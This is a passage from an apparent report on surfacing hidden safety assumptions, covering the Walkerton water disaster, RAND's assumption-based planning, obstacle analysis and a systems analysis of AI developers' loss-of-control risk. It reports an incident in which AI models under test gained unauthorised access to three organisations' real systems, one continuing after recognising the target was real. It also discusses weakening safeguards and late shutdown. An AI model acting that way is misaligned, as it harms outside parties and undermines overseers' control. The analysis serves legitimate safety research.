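Leveson accepts either government or private laboratories, as long as the designers ensure that the results reach the ministry. Ontario switched from government to private laboratories without ensuring this. Under a provincial guideline, any laboratory that found signs of unsafe water was supposed to notify the ministry's local office, which was then supposed to notify the Medical Officer. According to *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, part of the official Walkerton Inquiry report, a guideline was acceptable while government laboratories did the routine testing. In 1996 they stopped, and most towns turned to private laboratories, which the government did not regulate.

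The guideline relied on the assumption that a laboratory would report unsafe water to the authorities even though no law required it to. But a private laboratory worked for the utility and had a reason to keep its client's results confidential. The Walkerton Inquiry found that some private laboratories knew about the guideline and deliberately ignored it because they thought only a law could override confidentiality. Ontario already required laboratories that tested blood and other human samples to report certain diseases to the Medical Officer within 24 hours, but it had no such rule for laboratories that tested drinking water.

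In Walkerton, privatisation made the assumption vulnerable, but the assumption failed only four years later, when the utility changed laboratories. Leveson reports that in the first months of 2000 the town's laboratory repeatedly found bacteria that suggested surface water was getting into the supply, and notified the ministry five times. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not tell the Medical Officer. At the end of April, the utility switched to another private firm, A&L Canada Laboratories, which did not know about the guideline.

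On 17 May, A&L told only the utility that samples taken two days earlier contained *E. coli*. The utility's general manager hid the result and told health officials that the water was fine. The health department issued a boil-water advisory on 21 May. The Walkerton Inquiry concluded that if the Medical Officer had heard about the result on 17 May, he would have issued the advisory by 19 May at the latest, and that this would very likely have made the outbreak smaller. An earlier advisory could not have prevented the outbreak, because the bacteria had begun to enter the supply around 12 May.

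By then, the assumption had been stated. In 1996, the Ministry of the Environment prepared advice recommending that towns' contracts with private laboratories require the laboratories to report bad results directly to the authorities. The ministry sent the advice only to towns that asked for it, and did not check the contracts. In 1997, the Minister of Health asked the Minister of the Environment to change the law or give assurances that Medical Officers would be told of bad results immediately. The Minister of the Environment declined to propose legislation and replied that the guideline dealt with the matter. According to the Walkerton Inquiry, the government made no binding rule at the time of privatisation partly because of its "distaste for regulation". The government introduced a binding rule in August 2000, three months after the outbreak.

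Leveson thinks there is a good argument that a control structure designed with STPA would have prevented the accident. But she designed hers after the inquiry, when she knew which links had failed. The ministers' letters suggest that the government's main problem was that it was unwilling to act on an assumption its own officials had already found. Leveson concedes that no method will work if managers refuse to manage risk.

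### Two organisations with one job

Controllers can also fail when their responsibilities overlap. According to Leveson, each may think the other is acting, so nobody acts, or both may act and give conflicting commands.

Walkerton had an example of the first in 1998, when a ministry inspector found *E. coli* in the treated water with increasing frequency, and too little chlorine. Leveson describes how each recipient of the inspection report, or official with a duty to follow it up, responded:

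- The Ministry of the Environment, which was short of inspectors, never scheduled a follow-up visit.
- The commissioners in charge of the utility asked the general manager for an explanation and accepted his promise to fix the problems.
- The mayor and the municipality assumed that the utility would deal with it.
- The local public health inspector filed the report, assuming that the ministry would deal with it.
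- The head of the local health department assumed that the ministry and the commissioners would.

No written procedure specified who should act. Sending the report to more people did not make action more likely, because each new recipient was one more person the others could rely on to act.

The Überlingen collision is the standard example of conflicting commands, since the air traffic controller and TCAS gave one crew opposite instructions. Organisations can create such conflicts more slowly. In the late 1990s, Ontario's government told ministry staff not to enforce dozens of environmental laws that were still in force, so inspectors' instructions from the government conflicted with the law. Anyone who relied on the law as written was assuming that inspectors still enforced it.

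An analyst can find both problems by looking for every person or process that receives commands from more than one controller. For each, she asks what happens if none of the controllers acts, and whose command prevails if they disagree. The answer is often an assumption about what another controller will do. Leveson recommends that designers record what they assumed about how the controllers would coordinate, so that somebody can check it later.

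Two companies can share a false assumption even when one of them has written it down. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic, an AI developer, tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems, sometimes using simulated targets supplied by another firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in writing that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, they did have it, and models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April 2026, but neither firm knew about the mistake until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

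The false assumption also became part of the models' process models, because Anthropic had put it in their instructions. It does not fully explain what happened, since one model continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Either firm could have checked, and an analyst using a control structure that included both would have had to ask which one was responsible for confirming that the test environment was isolated.

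### The published safety rules of AI developers

Researchers had already tried STPA on narrower AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI company's internal use of its own models. The paper concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and suggests that developers use it to complement their existing safety measures or check what those measures cover.

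In a later study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the organisation around the AI. They analysed a generic developer of highly capable AI models. In their scenario, the company lets an AI coding agent change its own software and infrastructure. The danger is that people can no longer constrain, check, reverse or stop these changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based their model of the developer on public sources, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular AI models, and legislation. They then applied three methods, each to answer a different question.

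| Method | Question | Material it is designed for |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Is the intended control structure complete and coherent? | An early description of who will control what |
| STPA | How could the controllers' commands, or the lack of them, lead to a hazard? | A model of the control structure |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Could ordinary variation in people's work add up to a hazard, even if nothing fails? | Observation of how people actually work |

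Engineers use STECA when a system exists mainly on paper. They start from the concept of operations, a document that describes who the controllers are, what they may do and what information they will receive. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether every safety responsibility belongs to someone, and whether the controllers coordinate. If the document leaves something out, they record the gap instead of guessing what the designers intended. This makes STECA useful for finding unstated assumptions, because anyone who relies on the document has to fill the same gap with an assumption.

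AI developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their public sources. Their model of the control structure had 21 rows, and they found about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources describe technical safeguards in some detail, and most of the gaps there concern whether a safeguard is sufficient, for instance whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. The sources say much less about who sets the rules and who coordinates the people who apply them. Three patterns account for most of these gaps:

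- **Actions without a named controller.** The sources do not say who maintains the policy on access, who assesses catastrophic risk and writes quarterly summaries, who can pause or restrict the AI, or who reports incidents. The risk assessments and summaries correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders would expect to be able to check them.
- **Safeguards without a named policy-maker.** The sources name controls that limit what the agent can reach or do, but not who writes and updates the rules that these controls apply. Reviewers examine one change at a time, so they may not notice that many small exceptions have gradually weakened the whole policy.
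- **Power to expand without power to cut back.** The sources name a controller who can extend the AI's use, but no counterpart who can reduce it.

A reader who trusts the published rules is therefore assuming that somebody inside the company does these jobs. That may well be true, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have owners they have not disclosed. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious test runs, so somebody there had the authority to stop at least that activity. STECA can show which duties have no publicly disclosed owner, but someone has to look inside the company to find out whether those duties have an owner at all.

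The STPA part of the study has three controllers: a team responsible for safety and security, a software engineer and the AI agent. The safety team can shut the agent down. One unsafe control action is shutting it down too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team may be waiting for internal approval, or a warning may be stuck in a queue. No component has failed in either case. The company had assumed that people would have enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act.

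FRAM starts from everyday activities, called functions. Analysts describe each function by up to six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what regulates it and what time limits apply. They then trace how the output of one function affects the others. Suppose a developer writes a slightly vague request, a reviewer is slightly hurried and a warning arrives slightly late. Each variation is normal and harmless alone, but together they may let a serious error through. The R in FRAM stands for resonance, because such variations can reinforce one another as small vibrations do.

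Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions and found, among other patterns, that safeguards may weaken together. Over several months, staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision may be sensible, but all of them result from the same pressure to work faster. The company may be counting on one safeguard to catch what another misses, and that assumption becomes less reliable as they all weaken. Another pattern begins when the company installs a new model. The monitoring may still be tuned to the old one, so an assumption that was true the day before can become false.

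These results show what the methods can suggest but do not establish that any company has these weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues call the work exploratory, and their generic developer does not represent a particular firm. They kept the model simple and say that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The figure of 50 gaps therefore does not measure how unsafe AI developers are. The researchers also used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, and warn that this could have skewed which ones they considered.

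FRAM has the most serious problem with evidence, because it depends on observing how people work, and Carlucci and colleagues had access only to published accounts of how people are supposed to work. It also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs under imperfect conditions, which would be false of an AI agent that was deliberately evading its safeguards. To test their findings, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give auditors operational data, such as the number and age of exceptions to security rules and the time between an alert and a response.

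### Users, competitors and markets

Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the developer. They treat society as a stakeholder that the developer's decisions affect, so the developer's customers and competitors are not controllers in their model. It would be hard to add them as controllers. A competitor has no responsibility for another company's safety, although it can pressure that company to release a product early. A market issues no commands, so analysts have none to check for unsafe ones.

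The same difficulty arose at Walkerton. Residents asked the utility to use less chlorine because they disliked the taste. Farms in the area had typically kept 50 or 60 animals, and the existing wells could cope with the manure, but newer farms might have 1,200 pigs. Political pressure to cut spending led to fewer inspections. The residents, the farmers and the voters all affected the water's safety, but nobody had made them responsible for it.

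Defenders of STPA can reply that control includes more than giving orders. Leveson says that policies, shared values and the social setting also partly control what people do. This broad definition lets analysts mention a market but gives them little help in analysing it. If every influence counts as control, analysts still need a way to decide which influences to examine.

A more useful reply is that analysts can treat the market as a source of disturbance rather than a controller, and ask who is responsible for limiting its effects. In the Ontario analysis, Leveson concludes that somebody must control the land and water around the wells, even though farms are outside the water utility. Ministry officials had suggested such controls in 1978, when the utility built the well that later became contaminated, but the municipality had no legal power to impose them. STPA can identify a missing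 controller like this one, and the provincial government could have created the necessary power. The reply is weaker for competition between companies in different countries, where there may be no authority that could limit its effects.

Leveson also adds a system dynamics model to represent pressures that change over time. Its variables raise or lower one another, sometimes after a delay. In her model of Ontario, a cut in oversight raises the number of accidents only later. In the meantime, the lack of accidents makes oversight look unnecessary, so pressure for further cuts grows. The model includes budget pressure as an external input, so it does not explain where that pressure comes from. Leveson acknowledges that modelling all of a system's dynamics is usually impractical and that analysts have to choose the relevant parts. As with the table for the train doors, neither kind of model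 will reveal an influence that analysts have overlooked, such as a new competitor or a change in public opinion.

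## Assumption-based planning and group techniques

Assumption-based planning, the five-step procedure that RAND developed for the US Army, does not require a diagram of controllers. This makes it suitable for military planners, who must account for enemies, allies and voters whom nobody on their side controls. Analysts start with an existing plan and infer the assumptions about the world on which it depends. They can add a new competitor or a change in public opinion as soon as somebody notices that it would harm the plan.

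### Planning for a single future

In 1987, RAND began helping the Army with Army 21, an exercise in which planners tried to foresee how the Army might have to fight up to 30 years later. The planners collected data on trends, extended the important ones, described the world that would result and made plans for it. Dewar and colleagues consider this a good foundation if the most likely world has at least a 50% chance of occurring. Over 30 years, no single world is anywhere near that likely, so a detailed plan will probably be for the wrong world. Ben-Horin and Schwarz, in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, likewise call projections over 30 to 40 years "necessarily highly speculative". When the Soviet empire collapsed soon afterwards, the Army could no longer be confident in projections over much shorter periods either.

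Planners often respond to such uncertainty by preparing for a worst case, a world that contains every known threat. Dewar and colleagues object that if one of the threats disappears, planners can't tell which parts of the plan to drop without planning again. Their method ties each precaution to a specific assumption. It leaves out what to do if every assumption holds, so it does not produce a complete plan.

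### The five steps

| Step | What the planners do | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the assumptions behind the plan, and ask of each whether the plan would have to change significantly if it were false | Load-bearing assumptions |
| 2 | Ask whether a plausible event could break each one before the planning horizon | Load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, with the ways each could break |
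| 3 | Choose events or thresholds that would show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable | Signposts |
| 4 | Look for ways to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better | Shaping actions |
| 5 | Imagine a world in which the assumption has failed, plan for that world, and pick out what has to start now | Hedging actions |

Planners can do steps 3, 4 and 5 in any order, since each relies only on the results of steps 1 and 2. They can also stop early, and Dewar and colleagues think step 1 alone can be worth doing.

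In a 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the last three steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour in advance to lend a car is a hedging action, because it helps only if the breakdown happens. Hedging can undermine shaping, though. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone who meets a wild animal and stands his ground to discourage an attack. If he backs away to get a head start, he may provoke the attack.

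Whether an assumption is vulnerable depends on the planning horizon, the most distant date the planners consider. Without a horizon every assumption is vulnerable, because almost anything can change eventually. Dewar and colleagues suggest setting the horizon by how long precautions take to put in place. If an assumption looks safe for 25 years and a hedge against its failure takes eight years to put in place, the planners can leave it for later, because work on the hedge doesn't have to start for another 17 years. If another assumption looks safe for 20 years but its hedge also takes 20, work has to start today, and the horizon must reach at least 20 years ahead.

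Planners can use similar reasoning to decide which actions can wait. They can postpone an action if they expect a warning early enough for the action to take effect, or if the action would work quickly enough to help after the assumption had failed. Otherwise they should consider starting at once.

In step 2, planners should record every plausible way an assumption could fail. The Army once assumed it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, American voters wanted the troops home, or the threat disappeared. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners would not have picked the last as the most plausible, yet it is the one that happened. They therefore advise against shortening the list at this stage. If planners must shorten it, they should consult the organisation's leaders and drop the assumptions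 with the lowest risk, roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing.

In this step, Dewar and colleagues look for events that are plausible, that matter to the organisation, and that would be a change from today. Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions*, point out that Dewar aims the method at assumptions about what the future holds, not at those about how people hope the plan will perform. An engineer who borrowed the step would have to change the last of these three criteria, because an assumption about a system's environment can be false from the start, like the one about the shock absorbers at Warsaw. Pilots had been landing with one wing low in crosswinds for decades, so an analyst who considered only changes from today could have missed the event that violated this assumption.

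### Working back from actions to assumptions

Planners rarely write down the assumptions about the world that led them to choose an action, so analysts usually have to start from what the organisation intends to do and ask what would have to be true for that to be the right choice.

This works best on statements that rule out a reasonable alternative. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful because another army might sensibly prefer to defend, so the analyst can ask what the planners expect of future wars that makes attacking better. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less useful because every army wants good soldiers.

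Dewar and colleagues applied the method to an early version of the Army Modernization Memorandum, a ranked list of equipment improvements, and found only very general assumptions. The Army had drawn up the list as if money were unlimited, so it reflected few real choices and covered almost anything that could happen. The analysts concluded that the list was ready for analysis only after the Army had cut it to fit a budget. Safety requirements may present the same difficulty, because a document written before anyone has traded safety against cost or speed may contain few choices from which to infer assumptions.

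Analysts then have to persuade others that an implicit assumption is there, although no sentence states it. Dewar and colleagues argue from the weight of the evidence. To show that the Army's concept relied on effective long-range weapons, an analyst would note where the concept used the weapons, how it would suffer if they did not work, and that the documents contained no discussion of what to do in that case. The missing discussion suggests the assumption, because planners who doubted the weapons would probably have written a fallback. But they might have put the fallback in another document, or thought it too obvious to include.

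The analysts therefore need other sources. Dewar and colleagues recommend talking to the people who wrote the plan, and looking at speeches, testimony, earlier studies and what people say in meetings. For Army 21, they read the documents up to September 1990 on the Army's future concept of operations, and interviewed the concept's authors, who had just finished a draft. Their final list contains the 23 assumptions on which they and the authors agreed. Requiring agreement protects the list from the analysts' misreadings, but it also lets the authors reject assumptions they would rather not discuss, so this procedure is probably better at finding unrecognised assumptions than suppressed ones.

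A later RAND team made the search for assumptions more mechanical. In 1995, an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early 21st century. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed searched the main Force XXI document electronically for the word "will", which Army planners use both for what the world will be like and for what the Army will do. The word appears more than 470 times, and the search gave the analysts a first list of assumptions and actions. They found more in sentences with "can" and "may", and further actions in sentences with "must" and "therefore".

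The analysts then separated the statements about the world from the actions, and tried to connect each statement to an action with a "therefore". The document contains the word only five times. They learned most from the statements and actions they could not connect.

| What the analysts find | What it suggests | Example from Force XXI |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about the world with an action that responds to it | An explicit assumption that they can test | Change will be constant, therefore Army doctrine will be less prescriptive |
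| A statement about the world with no action | A decision that the planners have not made | Operations other than war will need a lot of people |
| An action with no statement about the world | An implicit assumption | The Army must find better ways to stop soldiers killing their own side |

In the last example, the analysts suggested two assumptions that would justify the action. One is that soldiers will find it harder to tell friend from foe on an emptier battlefield, and the other is that the public will tolerate fewer friendly casualties. Jackson's rule for requirements exposes missing premises in a similar way. But different premises can justify the same action, so analysts have to guess which one the planners had in mind and then ask them.

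The search produced 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions. Some of the implicit ones came from actions that the analysts could not connect to anything, and others from a general reading of the documents. The people responsible for Force XXI confirmed that the implicit assumptions underlay their thinking. RAND and the Army then sent the whole list to 36 groups of Army planners, and 30 replied. These reviewers thought several of the implicit assumptions were already false in some situations. One was that the Army could always force an enemy to fight. The reviewers accepted that this might hold in a conventional war, but not in operations other than war.

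The reviewers also rejected a written assumption, that Asia would be the region needing most attention. The authors had added it after one person suggested it in a comment on a draft, without linking it to any action. As well as leaving out assumptions that everybody relies on, an organisation's list can therefore include some that nobody uses.

More worryingly for the method, the reviewers proposed about three dozen implicit assumptions that RAND's analysts had not listed. Nobody had yet checked with the people who wrote the Force XXI concept whether it rested on these assumptions. If it rested on half of them, the analysts had missed nearly as many implicit assumptions as they had found.

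Dewar's 2002 book includes this technique and describes other ways to find implicit assumptions. One is to show the list to somebody who was not involved and say, "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." The newcomer may then add one that seems too obvious to have been left out. Dewar reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way.

He also warns that planners create new assumptions as they plan. In his example, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by modernising its factories in a novel way. The project stretches its finances, so the company depends on stable interest rates for three years. That assumption did not exist until the company chose its response, so nobody would have found it by studying the competitor. Similarly, when the designers of TCAS let pilots switch off its escape instructions, they came to depend on pilots switching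 them back on.

When a plan succeeds, people may turn it into standard procedure and forget the reasons for it. Dewar recommends revisiting the assumptions behind plans that are still working, when people have the least reason to do so.

Analysts can also start with changes in the world and work back to the plan. Dewar and colleagues suggest imagining a plausible change and asking which part of the plan it would damage. If that part depends on something missing from the list of assumptions, the analysts have found an implicit one. Analysts need to know the organisation well to find assumptions in its plans, but outsiders may be better at imagining changes because they have not learned to regard some as impossible.

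### One assumption through all five steps

One example is the Army's assumption that "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective," which qualified as load-bearing in step 1.

For step 2, Dewar and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately so that a dominant member cannot sway the rest. They asked each expert to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. The experts had to guess the Army's missions and how it fought, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions. Their questions showed which changes they thought both possible and important for the Army. Dewar and colleagues hoped that withholding 30 years of news would keep the experts from simply extending current events.

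The exercise had three rounds. The experts wrote questions on their own, revised them after seeing everyone else's, and finally ranked them and explained how they related to the Army's way of fighting. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, almost half as Army officers on temporary assignment, so their opinions probably varied less than their jobs did.

Two of the questions matched the assumption about weapons. One was about major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport, and the other was about whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. If a breakthrough could plausibly make the Army's weapons ineffective within 30 years, the assumption was vulnerable. Dewar and colleagues matched changes with assumptions through discussion, without a systematic procedure. They took four pairs to a three-day workshop.

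In step 3, workshop participants looked for signposts, which have to be clear and preferably hard to fake, since an enemy may send false signals. They chose demonstrations of new technology, the arrival of new systems in other armies, and the spread of ways to defeat stealth and precision guidance. Turning a demonstration into a working weapon takes a fairly predictable time, so these signposts would also give a rough schedule. Another signpost was a war in which the weapons plainly failed, but by then it might be too late to prepare. Dewar and colleagues recall that new anti-tank weapons caused surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War.

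The main shaping action in step 4 was to spend enough on research to keep the weapons effective. This included research into how an enemy might counter stealth and precision guidance, and how to defeat those countermeasures. Dewar and colleagues grant that this action may seem obvious, but argue that the analysis showed how much of the Army's doctrine depended on it.

Step 5 requires planners to describe a world in which the weapons no longer work, in enough detail to plan for it. Weapons developers would need to know what had defeated the weapons, and doctrine planners would need to know what the Army could no longer do, such as create the conditions for a decisive battle. The risk of surprise was a reason to hedge immediately, but Dewar and colleagues do not name a specific hedge for this assumption. Participants got further with the assumption that the Army would keep its leading role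 in maintaining global stability. For a world in which it had lost that role, they redesigned the Army around a small combat force, a large reserve for work at home, and regular soldiers to train the reserve.

Dewar reports that the finding led to changes in the doctrine, which then stated the importance of keeping the lead in long-range weapons. By 2002 he considered the assumption more secure, though somewhat less relevant. The Army may have been better prepared for the assumption to fail, but it did not fail, so nobody can tell how much the preparation would have helped.

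### When politics supplies the signposts

The workshop had much more trouble with signposts for the Army's global role. Participants thought that the United Nations might take over as the world's main peacekeeper. One UN intervention would be evidence of this change, but Dewar and colleagues doubt that even seven in a row would be conclusive, so somebody has to judge how much evidence is enough. Despite a concerted effort, the participants could not think of a single event that would clearly signal the change.

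Dewar and colleagues give a more encouraging example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, based on an account by the strategist Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Atlantic and assumed that the price of natural gas would hold. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their gas and oil markets. If relations improved and the countries dropped this limit, cheap Soviet gas could bring the price down.

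Shell's planners identified people who might lead a reform of the Soviet economy, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, a much clearer signal than any the Army's planners had found. Shell also hedged by trying to reduce the cost of the platform. But people retell this story because the planners turned out to be right. To judge how reliable political signposts are, one would also need to know how often planners watched the wrong people.

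### Several assumptions at once

Dewar and colleagues keep the work manageable by considering one broken assumption at a time. If a plan has M vulnerable assumptions and each can break in one way, there are 2^M − 1 combinations in which at least one fails. Ten assumptions give 1,023 combinations, of which only ten are single failures. Dewar and colleagues concede that some combinations have effects that no single failure would have, but they would analyse one only if somebody could show clearly that it needed special attention.

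This shortcut is risky in safety work. Three assumptions about people were false at once on the night of the Überlingen collision. Carlucci and colleagues found that pressure to work faster could weaken several of an AI developer's safeguards together. Analysts can find such cases without examining every combination if they take each plausible event and list all the assumptions it would break. Dewar and colleagues come close to this method when they note that one signpost can bear on many assumptions. In 1985, signs that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have affected American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO.

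### Repetition and the missing assumptions

Dewar and colleagues want planners to identify all the important assumptions, but admit that it is "clearly not possible to know when you have them all". They therefore rely on repeating the process. An assumption stays on the list for the next planning cycle unless events overtake it, so the list tends to grow each time.

Planners who keep adding assumptions to a list are making progress, but they cannot tell from its length how many are missing. If the same people repeat the same exercise, they are likely to overlook the same things. Repetition helps most when something has changed, such as who takes part or what the organisation has learned from a near miss. An army planning 30 years ahead has time for several cycles, but engineers may have to approve a design after one.

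Dewar and colleagues also argue that missing some assumptions in one cycle matters less than concentrating on the most important of those already found. This is sensible advice for busy planners, but it fits badly with their view that implicit assumptions are likely to be the most fruitful. Planners cannot know that an assumption they have not found matters less than the ones on their list.

### Making people argue with the plan

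Business researchers had been working on the same problem since the 1960s. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Mason says a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a proposed plan so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. He argues that existing techniques often fail to do this, and proposes a dialectical approach, which he tried out on corporate strategy. In such an exercise, one group defends the plan and another argues for a rival plan based on opposing assumptions.

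Organisations can also appoint a devil's advocate, who attacks the plan without having to propose an alternative. This may expose a weak assumption, which is Mason's first condition, but may not give the managers a better one. A rival plan does give them a better assumption, although it takes more work.

*Assumptional Analysis*, published in the same journal ten years later, develops Mason's idea into a more systematic procedure for bringing assumptions to the surface, analysing their effects and challenging them. Researchers also call a procedure of this kind strategic assumption surfacing and testing. It is meant for problems on which people recommend different strategies because their assumptions conflict.

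Such a conflict is useful because it gives people a reason to state what they would otherwise take for granted. A manager who hears a colleague recommend the opposite strategy from the same facts has to ask what the two of them believe differently. But the argument won't reveal an assumption that both sides share. If two groups disagree about how to expand an airline and both take cheap fuel for granted, neither has any reason to mention fuel. Bringing in outsiders may help if they don't share the assumption.

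In another technique, the premortem, a single group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. The premortem resembles step 5 of assumption-based planning, except that planners in step 5 already know which assumption has failed, while those in a premortem can suggest a cause that is not on anybody's list. A premortem may also make it easier to mention a suppressed assumption, since someone asked to explain a failure is not obviously being disloyal.

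### What a test would have to measure

Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that following a single plan over the years does not help unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and they call assumption-based planning a success on that measure because Army planners in doctrine and personnel had used it. But planners could find a method useful because it gives structure to their meetings, even if it misses most of the assumptions that matter. Dewar and colleagues also developed the method themselves, and had only recently begun to attract interest from outside the Army.

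Dewar offers somewhat better evidence in 2002. He acknowledges that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count, but says that a typical application identifies at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback, but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished, but it was partly prepared. These cases suggest that the method can find assumptions planners have missed, but they don't show how many it misses or whether a thoughtful colleague would have found the same ones without it.

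RAND researchers later applied assumption-based planning to a public controversy. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues worried that both experts and ordinary citizens struggle to compare such strategies because the subject is emotional and the uncertainty is deep. They asked whether the method could "help elevate the debate". That differs from asking whether it finds assumptions specialists have missed, because people may discuss two strategies more sensibly once they can see the assumptions behind each, even if experts already knew all of those assumptions.

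An experiment on any of these techniques faces a similar choice of what to measure. A group's ideas are easy to count, but they are not necessarily assumptions on which the plan relies. In the Force XXI study, which group did better depends on the measure. The Army reviewers suggested about three dozen new implicit assumptions, more than the 21 from RAND's analysts. However, the concept's authors had confirmed all 21 of the analysts' assumptions and none of the reviewers', because nobody had yet asked them about the reviewers' suggestions.

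## Deriving assumptions from a formal or simulation model

RAND's analysts and the Army's reviewers had to think of each Force XXI assumption themselves. Engineers who have a model of a system and its surroundings can sometimes calculate assumptions instead. In a formal model, they state facts about the world in logic so that software can work out what follows. With a simulation, they can run a plan under thousands of conditions and record where it fails. Either way, unlike the members of a workshop, they know exactly which possibilities the search covered, although it cannot cover anything the model's builders left out.

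### Working back from a failed goal

Obstacle analysis is a way to find the conditions under which a goal fails. Van Lamsweerde and Letier proposed it in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) because first drafts of requirements tend to be too ideal. For example, the designers of a journal's reviewing system might start with the goal that every review comes back within four weeks. In the paper, "goal" also covers assumptions about people and devices outside the software.

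Let G be a goal. Let Dom be the domain properties, which are the facts about the world that the engineers have put into the model, such as physical laws and regulations. A condition O is an obstacle to G if it passes two tests:

- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If O occurs in the modelled world, G fails.
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false. O does not contradict the domain properties, so it could occur.

The symbol ⊨ means that the right-hand side follows from the left, ⊭ means that it doesn't, and ¬ means "not".

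The second test removes impossible cases. Suppose a device must sound an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer proposes as an obstacle that the alarm stays silent during start-up and that, at some point, the device is running, starting up and low on pressure. This would defeat the goal, but this device can't be running and starting up at the same time, so the engineer can discard it.

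The engineers look for obstacles in three steps, which they can repeat:

1. Negate the goal.
2. Find a condition in the domain model that has to be true for the goal to succeed.
3. Replace the failure in the negated goal with the absence of that condition.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's example is software for scheduling meetings. The goal is that anyone invited to a meeting who knows about it and finds it convenient will attend. Its negation is that somebody meets all three conditions and never attends. According to the domain model, people attend a meeting only if it takes place and still suits them. This gives two obstacles: the meeting never happens, or something comes up at the last minute. The engineers can return to step 2 and choose another condition, that people attend only if the date they have in mind is the real one. The obstacle is now that a participant has the wrong date in mind,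 which an analyst using STPA would call a false process model.

Each obstacle points to an assumption. If a participant with the wrong date makes the goal fail, anyone who relied on the goal was assuming that participants have the right date. The engineers can keep refining an obstacle until they can describe a realistic sequence of events that leads to it and see how to deal with it. For instance, the participant may have the wrong date because someone sent her the wrong one or because she confused two meetings.

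Van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide patterns, which they checked once with proof software so that engineers don't have to repeat the proofs. One pattern, starvation, covers a library user who never gets a book because someone else borrows every copy as soon as it comes back. They use another to derive an obstacle for an ambulance service, in which a dispatcher reassigns an ambulance to a second incident before it reaches the first.

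The domain model can start with little detail. In step 2, the engineers can ask experts and clients what has to be true for the goal to be achieved, and add the answers to the model. This makes the method easier to start, but the results then depend partly on whom the engineers ask.

### How aquaplaning can drop out of a proof

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also analyse the textbook example of reverse thrust. The assumption is that when an aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning. They start with three domain properties, each of which leads to an obstacle.

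| Domain property | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| D1: wheels turn only if they are out | O1: the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not out |
| D2: wheels turn only if nothing is blocking them | O2: the aircraft is moving on the runway with blocked wheels |
| D3: wheels turn only if the aircraft is not aquaplaning | O3: the aircraft is aquaplaning on the runway |

A set of obstacles O1 to On is complete for a goal G if

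{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

In words, if none of the obstacles occurs, the goal is certain to hold. The three obstacles above fail this test with D1 to D3 alone, because those properties give conditions that are necessary for the wheels to turn but not sufficient. The engineers need another property, D4: if an aircraft is moving on the runway with its wheels out, unblocked and not aquaplaning, its wheels are turning. Adding D4 to the model makes the set of obstacles complete.

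Now suppose nobody on the team has heard of aquaplaning, so the model has no D3 and no term for it. The engineers find only O1 and O2. To complete the set, they follow a procedure from van Lamsweerde and Letier and write down a candidate obstacle, O\*, in which the goal fails although none of the known obstacles is present. In this case, O\* is that the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are out and unblocked but not turning.

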